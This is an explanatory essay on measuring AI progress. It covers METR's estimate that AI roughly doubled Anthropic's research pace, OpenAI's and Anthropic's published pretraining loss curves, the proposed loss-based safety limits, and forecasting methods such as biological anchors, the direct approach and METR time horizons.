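| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

In the last row, unlimited labour can at most double research input. In the middle row, input grows as the square root of labour, so $r$ would have to exceed 2, not 1, for progress to accelerate.

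Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from AI companies' staff, compute and relative prices, and got opposite answers from two ways of counting compute. The first counts raw operations. By this measure, compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers and labs have bought far more of it per researcher, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. The second counts only experiments that are a reasonable fraction of the size of a frontier model, because smaller ones may not be informative. With chips growing 3.3-fold a year and training runs about 4.1-fold, the number of such experiments a lab can run falls by about a fifth each year. Labs have kept spending on these experiments even as each one has become more expensive, which suggests that compute and researchers are poor substitutes. Only a few companies have relevant data, and their staff and compute grew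 together, so the data can't show which way of counting is right. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Other bottlenecks could make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls only from 1 to 0.505, so efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" in work whose results are easy to check, such as speeding up code. They expect AI to help less with designing new architectures, because the results are hard to check.

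They also tried to measure the feedback loop directly. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive, or doubled its productivity every 5 points. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimated that the actual gain since coding agents arrived is about 9% per point, or a doubling every 8 points. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain and that the actual gain per point has been rising.

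### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

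The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and includes the company's unreleased models. Scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall estimate was about twice the old rate, and it said 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

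Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in progress. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If that guess is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate, rather than the current 1.9 times. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about messier work.

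Outsiders can't check the guess of 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

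The result also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest progress sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had already crossed their early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

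### How much extra research that implies

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Suppose training compute and efficiency, the two factors in effective compute, had been growing equally fast. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency must grow three times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, research input grows as the square root of labour, so tripling research input takes nine times the labour.

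Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 and raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 from internal models.

This calculation magnifies any error in the starting figure. On the same assumptions, and if AI caused the whole acceleration, METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 implies only 1.4 times the labour, and its highest, 2.9, implies 23 times. The square root also assumes that labour substitutes moderately well for experiments, a question Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle. If labour were a poor substitute, as in the last row of the table above, no amount of it could triple research input.

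The assessment does give some evidence on that question. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of strong bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them. Davidson now thinks that AI labour grows much faster with ECI than previously expected. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but that it "could still go either way".

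### Was it reinforcement learning?

A rising score can also have other causes. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the slope of the industry's ECI trend roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and that OpenAI's models caused the change. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company's trend then has one sudden doubling in slope and is roughly straight before and after it. Nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because agents were too weak at the time. So the second may simply have come from Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

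METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. A company could move much more of its compute into reinforcement learning without its total compute growing any faster.

If AI were speeding up research across the industry, progress at the overall frontier should have accelerated a second time, and nostalgebraist sees no sign that it did. The public scores are too noisy to settle the question. The frontier in Epoch AI's scores rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 150.3 in October, and then to 162.5 in June 2026. The monthly gain was about twice as large after October as before it. But the June 2025 score has a range of more than 5 points, and a few months of slow releases could produce the same pattern.

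The shape of Anthropic's own curve is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026) replotted the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. On that reading, part of the 1.9 is a one-time gain from a larger model.

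METR and nostalgebraist disagree more about what has kept progress fast since late 2025 than about late 2025 itself, where METR also sees other causes. Later scores could help show who is right. A single switch to large-scale reinforcement learning should make the trend in scores steeper but still straight, while research that AI increasingly speeds up should bend it upwards again, unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly. Anthropic could settle more of the question by publishing how its reinforcement learning compute grew in 2025, since a large jump just before the break in the trend would support nostalgebraist.

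## Loss across successive frontier models

Pretraining loss is a measure of recent progress that reinforcement learning doesn't affect, but companies rarely publish it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 of its base models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022. Anthropic followed with its own loss curve twelve days later.

### OpenAI's losses

Pachocki published the figures to argue that developers should adopt loss as a common measure and base shared safety standards on it. Every model predicted the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The table adds the values that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and converts each loss to a perplexity:

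| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 |
| A model that produced new mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

The drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes each actual token about 16% more probable on average. Pachocki expects further abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2). According to Lorica, Pachocki also thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI itself.

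Loss fell very unevenly. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 nats per year until then and by 0.156 nats per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 nats would take more than three years at the slower rate and about five and a half months at the faster one.

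The ratio of 7.1 is fragile because its denominator, the early rate of 0.022, is very small. If that rate were 0.037, the ratio would be about 4. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's own range as four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The early line also averages a quick drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with a long stretch of almost no change. Starting the fit at GPT-4 would give an early rate close to zero, and the ratio could then be almost any size. Release dates add some error too, since a company may finish pretraining a model many months before releasing it.

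### How much compute the drop represents

Converting the drop into effective compute requires the irreducible loss $E$, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. If the reducible loss falls as $C^{-k}$, going from 0.91 to 0.76 multiplies effective compute by

$$\left(\frac{0.91 - E}{0.76 - E}\right)^{1/k}$$

For illustration, take $k = 0.178$, the compute exponent from the refitted Chinchilla formula. That exponent describes other text and other models, so OpenAI's could be quite different. The last two columns convert METR's two rates into yearly growth in effective compute, starting the slow year at a loss of 0.922 and the fast year at 0.900:

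| Assumed $E$ | Growth from 0.91 to 0.76 | Yearly growth at the slow rate | Yearly growth at the fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8-fold | 1.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.5 | 13-fold | 1.4-fold | 16-fold |

The same drop in loss could therefore mean less than three times the effective compute or thirteen times as much. If the floor were 0.65, which is still below the losses Pachocki expects, it would mean about 125 times as much.

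Pretraining compute across the field grew about fourfold a year, and most estimates of efficiency gains in pretraining are two- to threefold a year, so effective compute should have grown roughly eight- to twelvefold a year. Under either floor, OpenAI's base models seem to have gained far less than that in the slow years before 2026. With a floor of 0.5, the fast period is only somewhat above the expected rate. These results also depend on the exponent $k$. With $k = 0.10$ and the same floor, the slow rate becomes 1.7-fold a year, which is still low, but the fast rate becomes 140-fold, which would be extraordinary.

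### What could have caused it

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining during the two years before Spud. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months. That would have given OpenAI time to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary human research, and use its spare compute in a few overlapping scale-ups. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened.

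The other main possible cause of the break is AI-assisted research, which METR credits with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The date of the break doesn't show which cause was responsible, since coding agents were improving in the same months. But if AI assistance were the main cause, we would expect a break of similar size at other companies with good coding agents, and Anthropic's is less distinct. A backlog that only OpenAI had would explain the difference. Both causes could also have contributed, with AI helping OpenAI clear its backlog sooner.

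Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI had only increased training compute, the models would lie along a single scaling curve, while better methods would put the later models below it. Even that plot couldn't separate human research from AI research. That would require waiting to see whether the decline soon slows, as it should on gw's account, because a backlog runs out.

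The break might also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Toby Ord objected that recent models train with more focus on code, so a test on code would show a larger improvement than a test on other text. Raschka similarly expects some pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include. A change in the share of code that began in early 2026 could explain the timing of the break, and the improvement would be real but smaller on other text.

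The best evidence on this objection comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the losses of 19 such models on nine datasets, three each of web text, code and miscellaneous text. All nine were more recent than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the choice among them didn't change Ivanov's main result. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, but OpenAI could have changed its data mix more sharply than these developers did. Publishing the 13 losses on ordinary prose would answer the question directly.

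OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the switch can't have caused a break two years later. It may have affected the ratio, though, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for it. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4's loss would then be 0.96 nats per new token, and GPT-4o would have improved on it by about 0.05 nats instead of 0.006. Spread over the slow period, this correction would raise the early rate to about 0.037 nats a year and lower the ratio to about 4.

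OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, but random error is unlikely to account for a drop of 0.15 nats. If the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2 nats, even 100,000 independent tokens would give a standard error of only 0.006 nats. Tokens in the same file aren't independent, which makes the error larger, but all the models were tested on the same code, so much of the error cancels when comparing them. A more serious risk is that a small set happens to contain an unusual kind of code that newer models were trained on heavily.

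### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that the two companies each measured loss on their own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

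After Anthropic published its own data, METR added a comparison with OpenAI to its analysis. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the idea that OpenAI had a backlog, but a milder acceleration at Anthropic would still need a separate explanation.

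Very large training runs probably don't explain all of Anthropic's progress. Sam McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models, including models that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ operations. People outside the company can't calculate how much of the progress came from efficiency because they don't know how much compute the earlier models used.

### Similar loss, different ability

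Kaplan accompanied the curve with examples of models whose loss and ability don't match. The scores in the table, as oaoage reports them, are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 nats in loss but by 22 points in score. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

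Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough estimate of how much pretraining would match the gain from reinforcement learning. Neither was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 nats lower. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to a loss about 0.06 nats lower, or nearly three years of OpenAI's progress in pretraining before 2026. One pair of models is not enough to establish this rate, and the two could have differed in other ways.

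Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss score about the same, but they studied only base models, which have had no post-training, so these cases don't contradict their finding.

### Why the capability scores show no matching break

Loss and capability indices also changed pace at different times. The ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models, but the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed at the time. In early 2026 their loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) showed a matching change in trend. The MCI comes from METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

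Could this just be a matter of units? The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that equal steps on these scales aren't equal steps in ability. It compares loss to reaction time, which isn't related to human intelligence in a straight line, and the ECI to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of a point. So a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another. But changing the scale can't hide a sudden break. If the ECI were some smooth function $f$ of loss alone, then

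$$\frac{d\,\text{ECI}}{dt} = f'(L)\,\frac{dL}{dt}$$

$f'(L)$ is the same just before and just after the break, so if $dL/dt$ suddenly becomes seven times larger, the growth rate of the ECI does too, unless $f'(L)$ is zero there. Either the ECI depends on something besides loss, or the data are too noisy to show the break.

In a METR research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example to reason before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between the two factors. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

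The idea easily explains 2024, when reasoning improved and loss didn't. It explains 2026 less well, because the two factors would have to offset each other. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, 2 from pretraining and 13 from better use of output tokens. If the contribution from pretraining grows sevenfold, to 14 points, the other contribution must fall to 1 for the index to keep rising at the same rate. A company that moved staff and compute from reinforcement learning back to pretraining might see some trade-off of this kind, but it is unlikely to be so exact.

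Noise may also be hiding part of the break. Only a few months of models came after February 2026, and ECI scores can have ranges of more than 5 points. An industry-wide trend would also dilute a change that happened mostly at OpenAI. To test METR's idea, researchers could score all of OpenAI's models with the same small limit on output tokens. If the idea is right, the scores should rise slowly until 2026 and then much faster.

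### Loss as a basis for shared limits

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits work only if loss is a good stand-in for ability. Loss has an advantage over training compute, the more familiar basis for limits, because it also reflects gains in compute efficiency. Cotra, quoted by thezvi, calls loss a natural metric to track and set limits on.

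Ivanov's study estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. It covers reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and predicts each one's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer. The fit explains 90% of the variation in ECI. Among models with equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about 52% of the progress would have continued with loss held constant.

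If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure that it would, because open-weight developers were free to improve their pretraining. Companies under a cap would put more effort into everything else, which could push the share above 52%. Kaplan raises this shift as a drawback of the proposal and adds that the extra reinforcement learning might be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Lorica notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time to find better ways to train.

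Companies could also raise the measured loss without making a model less capable. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its loss is infinite because it gives some actual tokens a probability of zero. A milder version would mix the model's probabilities with 10% uniform random guessing. Each actual token would keep about 90% of its probability, so the loss would rise by about 0.105 nats, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model's most likely token would stay the same at every step. Inspectors could catch this trick, but Kaplan warns that ordinary choices about training and test format can also shift the measured loss.

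Anthropic would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers the limits are meant to prevent, although benchmark scores also have problems. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, made a more basic objection: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the loss axis. OpenAI could match abilities to losses only after training the models and seeing what they did. Someone who knew in 2023 that loss would reach 0.76 could not have inferred from that number that such a model would produce new mathematics.

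A limit doesn't strictly require that knowledge, because companies could pause training at small, regular steps in loss and test the model's abilities each time. But they would still have to choose the size of the steps, and a step of 0.02 nats is safe only if no dangerous ability can appear within it. OpenAI could use Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 to test whether loss predicts ability if, before training a model, it named the tasks it expects the model to manage in that range.

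## Forecasts with dates, and how they have fared

To predict when AI will gain an ability, a forecaster has to estimate what level some measure must reach before the ability appears, and how fast that measure is changing. Forecasters have used training compute, loss, and the length of the tasks that models can complete.

### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra took reference points, or anchors, from biology. The most important ones assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than the human brain:

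$$C = F \times H \times n$$

$F$ is the number of operations the network performs per second of thinking at human speed, with a central estimate of $10^{16}$. $n$ is the number of training examples, which depends on the number of parameters. $H$ is the horizon length, the number of seconds of thinking each example takes. An example of predicting the next word takes about a second, but learning to run long projects might require examples that last a year.

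Cotra was most uncertain about $H$. With 30 trillion examples, a number chosen for illustration, a horizon of half a minute gives about $10^{31}$ operations, nine hours gives $10^{34}$, and a year gives $10^{37}$. Cotra's own medians ranged from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$, and the final estimate was a weighted mixture:

| Anchor | What determines the compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | what one brain computes while growing up | 5% |
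| Short horizon | brain-like network, examples of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-like network, examples of hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-like network, examples of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | what all animals' nervous systems computed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | 10% |

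Cotra then projected when a developer could afford each amount, given larger budgets, cheaper chips and better compute efficiency. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Two years later, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the chances to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Some progress had been surprisingly fast, and Cotra had come to think that a less capable system could be transformative and that training on short examples might produce it.

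The forecast's weakest input turned out to be compute efficiency. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem on the same blog, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures put the actual growth at 10.7-fold, made up of 3.6-fold from compute and 3.0-fold from efficiency. Cotra had expected efficiency to grow only about 1.3-fold. If transformative AI takes $10^{12}$ times the effective compute of 2020, that is about 22 years away at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. (Cotra's median was later than this because the full model let spending growth slow down.)

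Cotra had acknowledged that efficiency was the input with the least research behind it. The estimate came mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered that rate because progress on narrow benchmarks might overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later estimates for language models range from 2.1-fold to tenfold a year. The figure of 3.0 is therefore uncertain too, but all of these estimates are well above 1.3.

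The forecast itself can't be scored yet, because 2052 is still far off. The post-mortem's case that 2052 is too late rests on newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. The post-mortem does show how much the date depends on a few growth rates. Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model gave a median of 2043, and when John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030.

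### The direct approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, based their forecast on a test instead of the brain. If an expert can't tell a model's work from a person's, even over a long text, the model must be about as competent as the person. The model's loss determines how much text the expert needs to tell the two apart.

Suppose a judge reads a text and starts with even odds on whether a person or a model wrote it. Let $p$ be the true probability of each next token in human writing and $q$ the model's probability. Each token multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by $p/q$, so the logarithm of the odds grows by $\ln(p/q)$. For human text, the average growth per token is

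$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = L - E$$

which is the model's reducible loss. A judge who wants odds of $o$ to 1 therefore needs about

$$k \approx \frac{\ln o}{L-E}$$

tokens. With a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token and odds of 100 to 1, that is $4.6/0.01$, or about 460 tokens. Chinchilla, at 0.157 nats, gives itself away after 29.

This judge knows every probability exactly. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert learns from the evidence more slowly by a constant factor $s$, which multiplies $k$. The table shows the compute a model needs before an expert would have to read 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, to reach odds of 100 to 1. It uses the refitted Chinchilla formula:

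| Slowdown $s$ | Reducible loss needed (nats) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0046 | $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| 50 | 0.023 | $3 \times 10^{28}$ |
| 250 | 0.115 | $3 \times 10^{24}$ |

Developers passed the compute in the last row years ago without producing transformative AI, so either experts are better judges than that row assumes or 10,000 tokens isn't long enough. Because the reducible loss falls so slowly, making $k$ ten times longer takes about 400,000 times the compute. Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch staff for estimates and got ranges (15th to 85th percentile) of about 10 to 289 for the slowdown and 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length of text. Under the refitted formula, going from one end of the first range to the other changes the compute estimate by eight orders of magnitude, and doing the same with the second changes it by nine. With default inputs, Epoch AI's interactive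 version of the model gave a median date of 2036.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow the range for the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, and researchers would compare them with the ideal judge. The required length is harder to measure. Barnett and Besiroglu also suggested checking the method on games such as chess and Go, where the compute used to reach mastery is already known.

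The method also relies on several assumptions about loss:

- **The floor is correct.** If the true irreducible loss is 0.05 nats below the fitted value, a model that has reached the fitted floor still gives itself away to an ideal judge after 92 tokens. Refits of the Chinchilla data have moved $E$ by more than that.
- **Loss on human text describes the model's own text.** Reducible loss measures how badly the model predicts people, but the judge reads what the model writes. Ivanov's model without the letter Z has infinite loss, but if tokens with a Z make up a thousandth of ordinary text, the judge needs about 4,600 tokens of its writing to notice that they are missing. The reverse can happen too, when small errors lead a long text astray.
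- **Evidence arrives at a steady rate.** One contradiction on page 40 can reveal more than all the pages before it.

Even if these assumptions hold, the result is only an upper limit on the compute needed. As the *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) notes, writing a software project that nobody can tell from an expert's is sufficient evidence of programming skill, but not necessary. A chess program can beat every grandmaster while playing moves no grandmaster would. The limit may also be far above the compute actually needed. The base model behind OpenAI's model that produced new mathematics had a loss of about 0.76 nats on code. If the lowest possible loss on code is 0.5 nats, an ideal judge could tell the base model's code from a person's after about 18 tokens.

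### Extending a trend in abilities

A time horizon avoids loss altogether. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes how METR calculates it. Human experts first do a set of tasks, and researchers record how long each takes. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success as tasks get longer. The horizon, $h$, is where that chance falls to 50%. A curve of this kind is

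$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{w}}$$

where $t$ is the human time and $w$ is the steepness. With $w = 0.86$, chosen for illustration, a model with a horizon of 10 hours succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks and 99% of the time on three-minute ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, all very short and hard to time reliably.

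In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. Estimates of the doubling time depend somewhat on the tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its figure for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used 170 days, which put 80% reliability on month-long tasks four years away. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, these rates give the following dates for 50% reliability:

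| Doubling time | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 170 days | February 2028 | October 2029 |

Errors in the horizons themselves affect forecast dates less than their size suggests. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves a date by about four months. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it changes the slope. This could happen if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

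A bigger problem is that success on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, performance on real work would trail performance on the test tasks by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

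The November update included tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The ECI and the time horizon show similar rates of progress. The ECI frontier rose by 15 points between June 2025 and June 2026. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that rise equals a doubling every four months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures favour tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can most easily use reinforcement learning.

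### Whether the inputs can keep growing

All these extrapolations assume that developers keep adding compute and finding better methods at roughly the recent rate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, examined whether the growth in compute could last. Training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continued, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025.

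The chips and buildings for such a run would cost about $200 billion. AI companies' revenue was growing threefold a year, and at that rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Spending has kept up so far. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The total computing power of installed AI chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. A frontier run used about 2.5% of that total in 2025. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world by about 2031.

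The largest runs would need several gigawatts of power, close to the average demand of a large city. Developers can spread a run over several sites, and may have to, because training compute has grown faster than the record for computing capacity at one site. That record has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

Epoch AI expected that good public text could run out before 2027, but that model-written text and other data, such as images and video, would make up for the shortage.

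Epoch AI concluded that growth could continue to 2030, and named investor confidence, regulation, and shortages of chips or power as the most likely reasons for a slowdown. If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year while efficiency kept growing threefold, and if the time horizon depends on effective compute, its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 4.9. The slowdown would be worse if having fewer chips for experiments also slowed research, and milder if AI sped up research enough to compensate.

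### Forecasts that have come due

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters' median prediction was 13%, and they didn't expect a score of about 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, on the last day the forecast covered. The forecast for MMLU was also too low, by about 11 points.

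In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen tested extrapolation on past results by fitting curves to the scores of smaller models and predicting those of larger ones. Over a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score on many tasks and 18 points for single tasks. So a forecast for one task can be far off even when the amount of compute is known.

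*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It first extrapolated a general rating of models by release date, then converted that rating into benchmark scores. For early 2026 it forecast 54% for models in a simple agent program and 87% for the best agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 74% in a minimal agent program and 81% in Anthropic's own tests. The paper had warned that its forecast might be too low because it left out recent gains from longer reasoning.

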